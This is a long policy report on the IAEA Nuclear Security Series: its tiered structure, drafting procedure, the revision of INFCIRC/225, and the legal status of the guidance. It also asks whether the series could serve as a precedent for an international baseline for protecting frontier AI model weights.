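# The IAEA Nuclear Security Series as a precedent for protecting frontier AI models

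## What the Nuclear Security Series is and why it is compared with AI security

The Nuclear Security Series is a set of more than 40 publications in which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) advises states on protecting nuclear and other radioactive material, and the sites that hold it, against theft, sabotage and other deliberate acts. States have good reason to want common rules because, according to the IAEA's *Objective and Essential Elements of a State's Nuclear Security Regime* (2013), security in one state might depend on how effective the arrangements in other states are. For example, plutonium stolen in one country could end up in a bomb in another. States can follow common rules only if they can all read them, but a full account of how a particular site defends itself would be very useful to thieves. The IAEA therefore publishes the general rules and leaves the particulars,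 such as the size of a guard force or the assumed strength of an attacker, to each state, which keeps them secret.

### Security, safety and safeguards

The IAEA is an intergovernmental organisation based in Vienna. A conference at the United Nations in New York approved its Statute in October 1956, and the Statute entered into force in July 1957. Under the Statute, the Agency's main objective is to increase the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity, so it promotes nuclear technology as well as helping states contain the dangers.

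The IAEA's work on those dangers falls under three easily confused names: safety, security and safeguards. According to the agency's *Nuclear Security Series* page, nuclear safety deals with radiation in normal use and with possible accidents, such as the failure of a cooling pump. Nuclear security deals with people who intend harm. Its formal definition covers preventing, detecting and responding to criminal or intentional unauthorized acts that involve nuclear or other radioactive material, or that target related facilities and activities. Under safeguards, IAEA inspectors check that a government is not diverting material from its civil programme into weapons.

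Safeguards treat the government as the suspect, so an outside body has to verify what it reports. Nuclear security relies on the government to protect against thieves, saboteurs and employees who help them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of AI governance that takes the IAEA as one of its cases, describes the resulting division of labour. The international authority handles verification and reporting, while national authorities handle domestic regulation and physical protection (the older term for securing nuclear material and facilities by detecting intruders, delaying them and responding in time). The IAEA therefore carries out inspections for safeguards but mostly gives advice on security.

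Safety and security both aim to keep people and the environment from harm, but a safety measure can weaken security. For example, an exit that lets staff out quickly in a fire may also let someone carry material out. The IAEA asks states to design the two sets of measures so that neither compromises the other.

For material under regulatory control, the Series' top document applies only to civil uses, a limit that matters for any comparison. Each state decides whether to extend the guidance to its military stocks.

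### The four tiers

The publications form four tiers, from general principles down to specific techniques. Secrecy is one of the subjects they cover, and tracing it from the top tier to the bottom shows roughly how the tiers differ.

The top tier of the series, the Nuclear Security Fundamentals, has a single publication, No. 20, *Objective and Essential Elements of a State's Nuclear Security Regime*. In about fifteen pages, it sets out the aim of a national regime and twelve essential elements, including threat assessment, criminal penalties and planning for an attack. Its main provision on secrecy is that national law should provide for regulations that protect the confidentiality of sensitive information. The IAEA defines sensitive information as information, including software, whose unauthorized disclosure, alteration, destruction or denial of use could compromise nuclear security.

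The three Recommendations set out the measures that states should take. The best known is No. 13, the IAEA's 57-page *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2011). The other two cover other radioactive material (No. 14) and material that has fallen out of regulatory control, for instance through loss or theft (No. 15). All three state that sensitive information needs protection but give little detail on how to protect it.

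Implementing Guides explain how a state can carry out the Recommendations. *Security of Nuclear Information* (No. 23-G) expands the brief provision in the Fundamentals into a programme. It covers the laws a state needs, the types of information it should consider protecting, and what to weigh before sharing any of it. Technical Guidance, the lowest tier, covers particular methods. One example is the 140-page *Computer Security Techniques for Nuclear Facilities* (No. 17-T, Rev. 1).

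The main users of the Series are regulators, along with police, customs and intelligence services, but companies that design, build or run nuclear facilities use it too. One advantage of the tiers is that the lower ones can change while the upper ones stay the same. The IAEA issued 29 new publications and seven revisions in the Series between January 2011 and late 2024, according to its *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2024), but No. 13 did not change in that time. States that have written their regulations around a text do not want it to change every few years. Lackner, in *Recommendations for the ongoing revision of IAEA NSS No 13*, gives this as a reason for keeping details in the lower tiers, where the IAEA can update them more often.

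### From the 1972 booklet to Revision 5

No. 13 began as a document much older than the Series. In 1972 a panel of experts convened by the IAEA's Director General produced a booklet of recommendations on physical protection. *The Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*, the IAEA's list of the document's versions, dates the booklet to June of that year. In 1975 the IAEA published a revised text as number 225 in its information circulars, or INFCIRCs. It revised that text in 1977, 1989, 1993 and 1999, and for the fifth time in January 2011, which is why No. 13's full title ends with "INFCIRC/225/Revision 5".

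The document developed alongside a treaty and repeatedly supplied material for it. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which opened for signature in 1980 and came into force in 1987, adopted parts of Revision 1, including its table for categorizing nuclear material. *Developments in The IAEA's Nuclear Security Series and Physical Protection Guidance Document* (Everton, Bayer and Carlson, 2010), written by officials of Australia's safeguards office, traces how the two texts influenced each other after that. The drafters of Revision 3 worked partly to bring the guidance into line with the Convention. Revision 4 then went beyond the Convention, with a separate chapter on sabotage and the concept of a design basis threat, which is the state's description of the adversary that a facility's protection must be able to defeat. Experts distilled objectives and twelve fundamental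 principles from Revision 4. The IAEA's Board of Governors adopted them in September 2001, and states wrote them into an amendment to the Convention in 2005. The guidance itself binds states only where they agree to be bound by it.

Revision 5 had several causes. The attacks of 11 September 2001 had changed what governments thought terrorists were willing to do, the 2005 amendment had given the treaty a new structure, and the IAEA had begun the Nuclear Security Series in 2006. According to the IAEA's *Nuclear Security Glossary* (2020), the first publication in the Series was Technical Guidance on border monitoring equipment, and the second covered nuclear forensics, which means tracing where seized material came from. Five broader Implementing Guides followed in 2008 and 2009, and the three Recommendations in 2011. The Fundamentals, which contain the principles that the rest of the Series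 is supposed to build on, appeared only in 2013.

This order of events shaped No. 13. While Revision 5 was still a draft, Everton and colleagues observed that it did not quite fit its tier because it contained details better suited to an Implementing Guide. The drafters kept those details deliberately, because many governments had already made INFCIRC/225 the standard in their nuclear trade agreements and a less detailed document might have been too vague for that purpose. According to Lackner, member states still generally regard No. 13 as more authoritative than the rest of the Series. The IAEA is now preparing a Revision 6 of limited scope, with a target date in the second quarter of 2029.

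### What is public and what is secret

The Nuclear Security Series is unclassified. Anyone, including a potential attacker, can download No. 13 from the IAEA's website. The confidential material is in lower-level national and site documents, which the IAEA does not write.

Competent authorities and operators produce most of these documents. A competent authority is a governmental body that the state has designated to carry out nuclear security functions. It can be a police, customs or intelligence service, but it is usually the regulator, which sets the requirements for nuclear sites, inspects the sites and approves their security plans. The operator is the company or government body licensed to run the facility. The IAEA gives the state full responsibility for nuclear security, which means that the state has to build and supervise the system. It also asks the state to ensure that the operator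 has prime responsibility for protecting the material and the site within that system. The regulator should be independent, in its functions and funding, of the operators and of any body that promotes nuclear energy.

A published rule therefore goes through several steps before a site puts up a fence or a guard post. The state assesses who might attack, the competent authority turns that assessment into requirements for operators, and each operator draws up a plan for its site. The text becomes more specific at each step, and more useful to an attacker. *Security of Nuclear Information* lists what adversaries would learn from a stolen protection plan: the obstacles, the number of guards and their weapons, the response force's size and approximate arrival time, and the locations of important targets. They could then prepare an attack with little effort or risk.

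The "limited access area", which Revision 5 introduced, illustrates the division. The published definition, which Everton and colleagues quote, amounts to a marked-out zone with controlled entry that contains the facility and its material. Any regulator can use that definition, but an intruder could not learn from it where an actual site's boundary runs, which gate has the weaker lock or when the shifts change.

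The same division lets states change the secret part without changing the public text. Everton and colleagues point out that the draft of Revision 5, the first revision since the 2001 attacks, did not contain the words "terrorism" or "terrorist". Their explanation is that Revision 4 already called on states to design protection against a defined threat, so a state could add suicidal attackers to its own definition without any change to the international rule.

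Attackers can learn from the published guidance too. Revision 5, for example, mentions that operators holding the most dangerous material may test their defences with mock assaults, known as force-on-force exercises. Publishing the guidance makes sense only if such general knowledge helps defenders more than it helps attackers. That seems likely for fences, guards and alarms, since any competent thief would expect them anyway.

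### Model weights and the appeal of the precedent

The comparison with artificial intelligence concerns the files that hold a frontier model's weights. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time, and its weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a security company's summary of a study by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, describes them as the learnable parameters that encode the core intelligence of an AI. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, even though the owner keeps the original. Developers often build restrictions on dangerous uses into the weights, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that a thief could remove those restrictions and redistribute the model. A rival state that stole weights might also eliminate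 years of a competitor's lead. *AI Security Priorities* describes protecting weights from the most capable attackers as one of the hardest problems in AI security.

People who want frontier models protected look to the nuclear precedent because it involves a small number of holders, and a failure by any one of them could harm everyone else. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimates that international governance would need to cover five to ten companies. It also finds that the supply chain for advanced AI chips is more concentrated than the one for fissile material. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three firms, while the dual-use nuclear goods under export control have 6 to 59 manufacturers each. There is also a regulatory argument. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (2025), Mitch, Malone and colleagues studied seven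 American regimes that enforce security standards in the nuclear, chemical, health care and other industries. The bodies that set up those regimes believed that market forces alone would not produce adequate protection. AI developers have made voluntary security commitments, but Mitch and colleagues doubt that these are enough while the companies compete and their practices differ.

Most proposals for an "IAEA for AI" are modeled on IAEA safeguards. Safeguards inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that AI capabilities offer nothing comparable to measure. This objection applies less to the Nuclear Security Series, because each state supervises its own sites and the international guidance can exist without inspectors' measurements. This makes the Series an attractive precedent, although outsiders have to take much of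 each state's supervision on trust.

The question is whether the same arrangement could support an international security baseline, a minimum level of protection that every holder of frontier model weights and sensitive AI research would have to meet. States would need rules general enough to publish, and each country would need a regulator able to turn those rules into specific, secret defences for assets that a thief can steal by copying.

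## How the guidance is drafted and approved

IAEA staff organise the writing of the Nuclear Security Series, but member states decide what it contains. National experts help draft each publication, a committee of state representatives reviews the draft twice, and every member state can comment between reviews. The process takes years, and it makes wording hard to change once states have agreed on it. The current revision of INFCIRC/225, the recommendations on physical protection, began with a review in 2019 and should take about ten years in all.

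### The fourteen steps

The procedure comes from an internal manual known as SPESS B, the IAEA's *Step by Step Preparation and Review Process* (2020). The manual also covers the agency's safety standards, which follow a slightly different route. For security guidance the steps are:

| Step | What happens | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A technical officer on the IAEA staff writes a project proposal | 1 month |
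| 2 | An internal committee reviews the proposal | 2 weeks |
| 3 | The Nuclear Security Guidance Committee approves the proposal | 3 months |
| 4 | The Commission on Safety Standards receives the proposal for information, if it overlaps with safety | none set |
| 5 | The technical officer and outside experts write the draft | 2 to 12 months |
| 6 | The internal committee reviews the draft | 1 month |
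| 7 | The guidance committee clears the draft for comment | 3 months |
| 8 | Member states comment, normally within 120 days | 5 to 7 months |
| 9 | The technical officer answers the comments and revises the draft | 1 month |
| 10 | The internal committee reviews the draft again | 2 months |
| 11 | The guidance committee reviews the draft again and approves it | 2 months |
| 12 | The IAEA's Publications Committee approves the text and editors prepare it | 4 months |
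| 13 | The Board of Governors approves Fundamentals and Recommendations | 3.5 months |
| 14 | The IAEA publishes the document | 1 month |

With a year for drafting, these minimum times add up to about three years for an Implementing Guide and a few months more for a Recommendation.

States settle the scope and objective of a publication before anyone drafts it, through a project proposal formally called a Document Preparation Profile. If the drafters later want to change either, the technical officer must revise the proposal and take it through the approval steps again.

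The technical officer proposes the outside experts, some at the suggestion of committee members, and IAEA directors approve the choice. The experts write with the later reviews in mind. For example, the terms of reference for the group drafting Revision 5 of INFCIRC/225 (IAEA, 2009) called for a text that could win broad consensus at a later technical meeting.

At step 8 the IAEA sends a diplomatic note to member states and posts the draft on its website. Each state should consult its own regulators, companies and other interested bodies, then send one combined set of comments. Under the manual, states should raise all their comments at this point. When the committee sees the draft again at step 11, its members are supposed to check only whether the IAEA has dealt properly with those comments.

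Under the manual, only the top two tiers, the Fundamentals and the Recommendations, go to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states. Implementing Guides and Technical Guidance go straight to publication. According to a footnote in the manual, this rule still needs confirmation. The IAEA schedule for Revision 6 of INFCIRC/225 also casts some doubt on the rule, because it labels the Board's step as one for safety publications and gives no date for it. However, the schedule leaves enough time between editing and publication for the Board to act.

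### The Nuclear Security Guidance Committee

The IAEA established the Nuclear Security Guidance Committee in 2012. According to the IAEA's *The International Benchmark for Nuclear Security*, the committee meets twice a year and had representatives from 60 countries in its fourth term. The World Nuclear Transport Institute (WNTI) describes it as a standing committee open to all member states. WNTI's *Chair's report* (2025) records 74 participants from 49 countries and five international organisations at the committee's 27th meeting. Most of the IAEA's roughly 180 member states were therefore absent, and the 120-day comment period is their main chance to influence a text.

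The committee works by consensus, and the manual contains no voting procedure. In practice, this usually means that a text goes forward unless a state objects strongly enough to stop it. The committee sometimes uses "silent approval", in which a text sent to members passes unless someone objects by a deadline.

Drafts that overlap with safety also go to one or more of the IAEA's safety committees, which can catch conflicts that security specialists might miss. For example, a recent draft listed the quantity and form of nuclear material in transport as possibly sensitive information. Japan's regulator pointed out, through the transport safety committee, that safety rules can require package labels to display this information so that emergency workers know what they are dealing with. The IAEA agreed to add a footnote.

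Industry also takes part in the drafting. WNTI, which represents companies that transport nuclear and other radioactive material, keeps a library of committee papers for its members, which it says includes drafts, project proposals and a table of member states' comments. Its chief executive, Peter Bryant, attended a drafting meeting in August 2025 as an international expert. According to WNTI's *RSS Summary Meeting Report* (2025), he also chairs the revision of No. 14, the Recommendations on radioactive material. Regulators will apply that document to WNTI's members.

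Companies can also comment in writing. ENISS, which represents European nuclear operators, commented alongside national regulators on the IAEA's project proposal *Computer Security of Operational Technologies and Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2025), and the IAEA accepted its suggestion for a clearer title. But if an observer organisation's comment conflicts with a member state's during the 120-day period, the technical officer must give precedence to the state.

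### Consensus in one comment table

One example is the draft of *Information Security for Nuclear Security* (working number NST070), which will replace the Implementing Guide *Security of Nuclear Information*. The committee approved the project proposal in June 2022 and was reviewing the draft for the second time in May 2025. The table of comments from that review, in the IAEA's *NST070, Information Security for Nuclear Security*, lists 46 comments from seven countries, including a thank-you from Finland. The IAEA rejected six and accepted the rest, often with changes to the proposed wording.

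The IAEA rejected a comment from Australia about the draft's examples of labels that a state might use for sensitive documents, which included "confidential". Australia objected that businesses often put this word on letters containing personal information, whereas a state may attach legal and storage requirements to it. It proposed "secret", "protected" and "official: sensitive" instead, and asked whether the IAEA had surveyed the labels that states use. The IAEA did not mention a survey in its reply. It kept the old list because the labels were only examples, "confidential" was well understood, and the original guide had been a consensus publication. A new list would also have required changes to an annex that states had agreed by consensus.

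Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation, had more success with an objection about procedure. The draft referred readers to a joint safety and security glossary for some definitions. Rosatom objected that this glossary was not part of the Series and that the committee had never approved it. The IAEA removed the references and explained the terms in the text or footnotes, but did not add the separate glossary Rosatom wanted. It left "information security" undefined because the revised top-tier documents are due to define it.

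Australia had a practical reason for its change, but the IAEA kept wording that states had approved before. Rosatom needed only to show that the committee had not approved something. In each of the other rejections, the IAEA also relied at least partly on an earlier approval or on a request from other states. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for instance, argued that what the draft called "information" was closer to what most people call data. The IAEA replied that the drafters had debated this heavily, but that new definitions could make the guide inconsistent with treaties and with earlier publications in the Series.

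Both Rosatom and the IAEA cited the project proposal in disputes over the draft. Rosatom argued that the draft went beyond the purpose approved in the proposal by advising states on their national systems for protecting information. The IAEA agreed and reworded several paragraphs to limit them to nuclear security. But when Rosatom asked to restore the guide's old title, the IAEA refused, saying that the committees had accepted the new title along with the proposal. Rosatom also asked the IAEA to remove the draft's links with nuclear safety and with the accounting of nuclear material. The IAEA rejected this request too, but the table repeats the explanation about the title, which does not address the request.

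The committee no longer expects new proposals at this late stage, so the IAEA had an extra reason to resist them. States may have won larger changes in the earlier 120-day round. After the meeting, the draft went out for silent approval. StJohn-Green's *Why Nuclear Security Needs Information Security* reports that it had reached step 12 by mid-2026. Revising this one Implementing Guide has therefore taken more than four years since its proposal was approved, and the guide still has to be edited and published.

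### The revision of INFCIRC/225

Revising the top-tier documents takes even longer. The IAEA began reviewing the Recommendations in 2019 and held three meetings on No. 13, the Series' version of INFCIRC/225, over the next year and a half. More than 100 people from over 60 states took part. In December 2020 the committee recommended a limited revision of all three Recommendations. It approved the project proposals only at the end of 2024, by which time the plan also covered the Fundamentals.

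Drafting began in early 2025. The experts held a third consultancy meeting in August of that year, and a technical meeting was due to follow in October. The remaining dates for INFCIRC/225, according to the IAEA schedule, are:

| Stage | Planned date |
|---|---|
| End of drafting | February 2027 |
| First committee review | June 2027 |
| Comments from member states | July to October 2027 |
| Second committee review | June 2028 |
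| Publication | April to June 2029 |

The committee met in December 2025 and planned to meet again in June and November 2026. In early 2026, GRS, a German nuclear safety organisation that tracks IAEA drafts, still listed the revision at step 5, the drafting stage. Neither of the 2026 meetings was due to review a draft, so the text was probably still being drafted as of December 2026.

Part of the delay comes from revising four documents together. They use some terms inconsistently, and a change to one may require changes to the others. No. 13 also does not refer to the Fundamentals, which came later. The revision should fix such problems and add a limited amount of text on subjects such as computer security, insiders and keeping a site secure through a pandemic. It should also clarify what counts as a "nuclear facility" and how serious sabotage has to be before particular protections apply.

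Under the proposal, drafters should generally keep the existing structure and level of detail. Before changing a passage, they should ask whether it is already broad enough for a lower-tier publication to supply what is missing.

### A limited or a fuller revision

Lackner supports a limited revision, mainly because a new text takes time to reach the rules that operators follow. Some agreements require states to follow every new revision of INFCIRC/225, but many others refer to a particular one, and some national laws are based only on its principles. Lackner expects the delay to grow with the size of the changes, perhaps until it overlaps with the next revision. The drafters also need the agreement of all member states, which is easier to get for a short list of changes. Canada's regulator similarly warned that consensus on the proposed guidance for industrial control systems would be difficult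 across many kinds of facility, and that drafting might take longer than planned.

Even a limited revision of No. 13 has gaps to fill. Lackner points out that the text never uses the term "computer security" and mentions cyberattacks in only two paragraphs. She would add short references to computer security throughout, since a separate chapter might suggest that it was optional. She would also avoid naming particular technologies wherever possible, because the text has to last at least ten years.

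Matthew Bunn and four co-authors asked for more in *IAEA Nuclear Security Recommendations (INFCIRC/225): The Next Generation*, drawing on commitments that governments had made at the Nuclear Security Summits, four meetings of world leaders between 2010 and 2016. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, builds on both their report and Lackner's paper in *Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape* (2026), which adopts many of Lackner's suggested sentences and goes further. For example, NTI would make certified training a standard expectation for security staff and have states keep weapons-usable material at as few sites as their needs allow. Every additional site adds some risk of theft, but according to NTI no version of INFCIRC/225 has dealt with the number of sites.

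NTI and Lackner both want technical methods to stay in the lower tiers. They disagree about how many new expectations the Recommendations should set.

NTI's case depends on the claim that international consensus has advanced since 2011. More than 30 countries endorsed a summit commitment on insider threats, and more than 20 have pledged to minimise civilian use of highly enriched uranium, which can be used in bombs. But these commitments were voluntary, and revising INFCIRC/225 also requires the agreement of states that did not make them. Rosatom's comments on NST070 show how readily a state can object when it thinks a draft exceeds the IAEA's remit. The case is stronger for highly enriched uranium, because the IAEA's General Conference, which is open to all member states, has repeatedly endorsed minimising its use.

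The approved proposal favours Lackner's approach. It already lists insiders and computer security, so the drafters can strengthen those passages without reopening the scope. It does not list a reduction in the number of sites, although it allows further discussion of other topics raised in the review.

The best argument for a fuller revision is the long wait for the next one. By Lackner's count, the IAEA has revised INFCIRC/225 about once every ten years, and the gap between Revisions 5 and 6 will be about 18 years if the schedule holds. A subject left out of this revision might not be added until around 2040. Lower-tier guides can make up for some omissions. For instance, a guide can explain how to secure a computer network because INFCIRC/225 already calls for protection against cyberattack. Guides help much less where the Recommendations contain nothing for them to explain. NTI's advice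 to keep weapons-usable material at fewer sites is therefore one of its strongest candidates for inclusion in Revision 6.

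## Why the documents are guidance and not binding standards

States spend years agreeing on the wording of INFCIRC/225, but the document does not itself bind them. Parts of it have gained legal force because governments have copied its principles into a treaty and cited it in their laws and trade agreements.

### Guidance, standards and treaty obligations

A treaty obligation is a duty that a state accepts under international law, usually by ratifying the treaty. If the state neglects the duty, other parties can complain that it has broken the law. Guidance is advice that a state may follow, adapt or ignore. The verbs usually distinguish the two. Treaties use "shall" for duties. In the Nuclear Security Series, the IAEA uses "should" for measures in its Recommendations and "could" for methods in its Implementing Guides.

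The word "standard" adds to the confusion because people use it in two ways. A briefing by Sandia National Laboratories (2012), a US government laboratory, describes INFCIRC/225 as the "de facto international standard" since 1975, meaning that people in the field generally accept it. At the IAEA, a standard is a safety document that the agency issues under a specific power in its Statute.

The IAEA can "establish or adopt" safety standards to protect health and minimise danger to life and property. The standards apply to the agency's own operations and to operations that use materials, equipment or information it has made available. They apply to a state's other nuclear activities only if the state asks. A state that never accepts the agency's help is therefore about as free to depart from the safety standards as from the security guidance.

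The Statute gives the IAEA no similar power over security. Its provision on theft and sabotage requires the agency to protect nuclear material in its own possession. The IAEA does not issue its security guidance as safety standards, although one could argue that a rule against sabotage counts as one because it also minimises danger to life and property. According to the IAEA's *Safety Standards and Security Guidelines*, the safety standards cover nuclear, radiation, transport and waste safety. The agency issues the security guidance under its general role of helping states that want help, and the Statute requires it to respect their sovereign rights when it does so.

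Paragraph 1.11 of INFCIRC/225/Revision 5 applies the same idea to physical protection. Under it, the document's "recommended requirements" are not mandatory for a state and do not infringe its sovereign rights. Both words apply because the IAEA recommends the measures to the state, and they become requirements for the operator if the state's regulator adopts them.

The paragraph is consistent with Fundamental Principle A, the first of twelve principles in the Amended Convention, the treaty on physical protection. Under Principle A, responsibility for a state's physical protection regime "rests entirely with that State". The principle does not define how much protection is enough. The IAEA is not to blame for a theft and cannot order a state to improve its protection.

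### The case for leaving the details to states

The argument for non-binding guidance has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Protecting nuclear sites involves police, soldiers and intelligence services, which states treat as matters of national defence.
2. Threats differ between countries, so detailed rules that suit one country may be wrong for another.
3. A detailed obligation means little unless other states can check compliance, and checking would require disclosure of how sites defend themselves.
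4. States should therefore agree on advice about the details and keep the decisions for themselves.

The point about national defence is strongest for military stocks. The Amended Convention does not apply to nuclear material that a state uses or keeps for military purposes, according to the text in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). Its preamble records only an understanding that such material receives stringent protection. A civil power station is less sensitive, but its defence may still depend on armed police or troops whose numbers and readiness a government would not want to negotiate with other countries.

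Differences in threat are a good reason for flexibility, but they still allow a common minimum. The original 1980 Convention set one for international transport. For example, when parties store the most dangerous material during such transport, they must restrict access to people whose trustworthiness has been determined and have guards in close contact with response forces. A party may not export nuclear material without assurances that the material will be protected as required on the journey. States accepted these fairly concrete duties for material that would cross other countries' territory, but they have been much less willing to accept them for material that stays within their own borders.

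The premise about checking is the weakest of the three. A confidential inspection by one trusted partner discloses far less than a public report. Everton and colleagues describe an arrangement that lets American officials make consultation visits to certain Indian reprocessing plants, where workers separate plutonium from used fuel. The visitors may observe the perimeter and access points, see the central alarm station and agree on a confidential joint report. The arrangement shows that some checking is possible, but not that India would give the same access to every other party to a treaty, some of which might be hostile.

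### The danger to other states

The main argument for binding standards is that a state with weak security endangers people who have no say in its decisions. Each state pays the full cost of its own guards and alarms, while other countries receive part of the benefit. A government that considers only its own interests will therefore tend to spend too little. Thieves also have a reason to choose the weakest site they can find, so strong protection in most countries does not make up for neglect in one.

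The Amended Convention addresses part of this problem. If sabotage is likely to spread radiation to other states, the state where it happened must take steps to inform them as soon as possible. States must also help recover stolen material when another state asks. But these duties mostly begin after an incident or a credible threat. Before that, a state must maintain an "appropriate" protection regime, which its neighbours have no right to inspect. Parties "shall" consult one another, as appropriate, about protection during international transport, but they only "may" consult about domestic protection.

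The two arguments are partly compatible. Differences in threat and the need for secrecy are reasons to let each state choose its own guard numbers and barriers, but not to let a state fall below any reasonable minimum. A treaty could therefore bind states to broad principles and leave the details to guidance, which is roughly what governments did in 2005.

Since then, states have not moved towards accepting more outside control. Ministers at the IAEA's 2020 security conference reasserted that responsibility rests entirely with each state. The corresponding statement in 2024 added the words "mindful of the sovereign rights of every Member State", but it came only from the conference's two co-presidents. *Sustaining Attention on the Security of Nuclear Materials and Facilities* (Holgate, 2025) reports that states that have long challenged the IAEA's role in security blocked consensus on the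 conclusions.

### How a treaty made the principles binding

The original Convention dealt mainly with material in international transport. The 2005 Amendment extended it to domestic use, storage and transport, and to the protection of nuclear facilities against sabotage. Each party must now have a legal framework, a competent authority and a protection regime. It must also apply these twelve principles:

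| Principle | Content |
|---|---|
| A. State responsibility | The state is entirely responsible for the protection regime within its borders |
| B. International transport | A state's responsibility continues during transport until another state properly takes over |
| C. Legal framework | The state sets requirements, licenses activities, inspects sites and punishes violations |
| D. Competent authority | The regulator has adequate powers and resources and is independent of bodies that promote or use nuclear energy |
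| E. Licence holders | Operators and shippers have prime responsibility for carrying out protection |
| F. Security culture | Every organisation involved gives security culture due priority |
| G. Threat | The state bases protection on its current evaluation of the threat |
| H. Graded approach | Requirements reflect the threat, the material's nature and attractiveness, and the possible consequences |
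| I. Defence in depth | An attacker has to overcome several layers of protection |
| J. Quality assurance | Programmes give confidence that sites meet the requirements |
| K. Contingency plans | Operators and authorities prepare for theft and sabotage and practise their plans |
| L. Confidentiality | The state requires protection of information that could help an attacker |

This part of the guidance became law, but the obligation is weak. States "shall" apply the principles only "insofar as is reasonable and practicable", and most of the principles use "should". A state may also exempt material if it reasonably decides that the material does not need such protection. A state with no regulator would clearly be in breach, but one with a poorly funded regulator could argue that it had done what was practicable.

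The treaty does not include the detailed recommendations. Its preamble recognises that internationally formulated recommendations can provide guidance on effective protection, but no article requires states to follow them. The UN's 2005 convention on nuclear terrorism goes slightly further, requiring its parties to make every effort to adopt appropriate measures to protect radioactive material, "taking into account" relevant IAEA recommendations. A state could still comply if it seriously considered a recommendation and then rejected it.

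Even this limited obligation was slow to take effect. The Amendment needed ratification from two thirds of the Convention's parties, but by May 2010, nearly five years after its adoption, only 36 of 143 had joined. It entered into force on 8 May 2016, after Nicaragua became the 102nd party to join. It binds only the states that have accepted it. Holgate counted just five new ratifications in the two years to mid-2025, including one by South Africa, which had often been sceptical of stronger nuclear security measures and still holds civilian highly enriched uranium.

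Holgate also points out that the treaty has no mechanism for holding violators accountable. Parties can take a dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but a state can opt out of both when it joins. Another government would also need evidence of poor protection to bring a case, and the treaty does not require a state to hand over information that would jeopardise its security.

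### National law and trade agreements

When a government writes the guidance into national law, operators must follow it and can lose their licences for ignoring a measure that the IAEA only recommended. The guidance still does not bind the government, which remains free to change its law.

National law can also put pressure on other countries. A US export regulation, reproduced on FindLaw, requires recipient countries to provide protection "at least comparable" to the recommendations in INFCIRC/225/Revision 5. Other countries have no duty to meet this condition, but those that don't may not receive American nuclear exports. The rule names Revision 5 and its publication date, so the US regulator will probably have to amend it before Revision 6 can apply.

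Supply agreements make the same condition a commitment between governments. In 2010, according to Everton and colleagues, all of Australia's bilateral agreements for supplying uranium required each party to apply the INFCIRC/225 recommendations to the material concerned. The United States and Canada had similar provisions in theirs. Some agreements also provide for reviews. Under Australia's agreement with the United States, the two governments periodically review whether protection is adequate, and either can ask for a review if it thinks the measures need to change.

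This is the strongest route, because the supplier chose the condition, can ask questions about it and has something the buyer wants. It is also the narrowest, because the promise applies to the material and equipment under the agreement and may not cover a stock that the buyer produced itself. A country that needs no foreign supplies can avoid such promises.

Suppliers also depend on wording they do not control. If a future revision of INFCIRC/225 contained less detail, suppliers could also name some of the IAEA's Implementing Guides in their agreements. Everton and colleagues doubted that this would work, because the guides might be too prescriptive to serve as legal obligations. Amending the agreements would also take considerable effort, even for minor wording changes.

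### The summit pledges

The Nuclear Security Summits added political promises to these legal routes. The most general of these came from the 2014 summit in The Hague, where 35 states sponsored a joint statement on strengthening nuclear security implementation. The Netherlands sent the statement to the IAEA, which circulated it that October as INFCIRC/869 so that other member states could join. An INFCIRC number means only that the IAEA has distributed a document, and it gives the document no legal force.

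NTI's *Guide for Implementation and Building Confidence* sets out four commitments in the statement. Subscribing states undertake to:

- subscribe to the Nuclear Security Fundamentals;
- "meet the intent" of the three Recommendations and of a separate code of conduct on radioactive sources;
- keep improving through self-assessment and periodic reviews by foreign experts;
- ensure that the people accountable for security are demonstrably competent.

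The statement also lists 14 optional actions, such as sharing good practices or contributing to the IAEA's Nuclear Security Fund.

Once a government had publicly pledged to meet the intent of INFCIRC/225, it could no longer dismiss the guidance as mere advice without embarrassment. But the pledge left states considerable latitude. The Nuclear Security Summit's later *Joint Statement on Certified Training* describes them as acting "at their own discretion". The 35 states that originally made the pledge, listed in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Kingdom of the Netherlands* (2014), included the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Israel, but not Russia.

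The summit pledges have lasted less well than their sponsors hoped. Jordan joined INFCIRC/869 in 2015 and Switzerland in 2020, but in June 2025 Holgate, a former US ambassador to the IAEA, found that most of the 11 circulars from the summits were dormant. Only INFCIRC/908, on insider threats, had gained any new countries in the previous five years. The Nuclear Security Contact Group, which leaders set up in 2016 to carry on the work, was moribund, and the pledges that companies made at parallel industry summits appeared forgotten.

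Existing signatories may still be keeping their promises even if no new states sign, since laws that some may have changed years ago could still be in force. Public reporting is another sign of whether they are, although a state can protect its sites well and publish little about them. Holgate cites NTI's 2023 index, in which only 24 of 47 countries with significant nuclear facilities had reported publicly on their progress in the previous two years. Reporting scores had fallen in 16 countries and risen in five. Other governments therefore had less evidence that the promises were still being kept, and no legal right to demand more.

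### A regulator that follows the spirit of the text

According to Lackner, many national regulators report that their states follow the "spirit" of INFCIRC/225 but not necessarily its exact words. This is particularly common in countries with advanced nuclear programmes, which often use performance-based regulation. A performance-based regulator sets a result, such as delaying intruders until armed police arrive, and lets the operator decide how to achieve it, whereas a prescriptive regulator tells the operator what to install, such as a certain kind of fence. INFCIRC/225 lets each state choose its approach.

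Suppose INFCIRC/225 recommends a particular barrier, and a regulator lets an operator use a deep underground vault instead. The regulator has not violated INFCIRC/225, which is not mandatory. It can also satisfy the Amended Convention, since the principle of defence in depth requires several layers of protection but does not specify that barrier. Under INFCIRC/869, it needs to meet only the intent of the recommendation. The American export rule requires comparable protection, so a good vault should qualify. A supply agreement that requires the parties to "apply" the recommendations might cause more difficulty, but the supplier could examine the vault and accept it.

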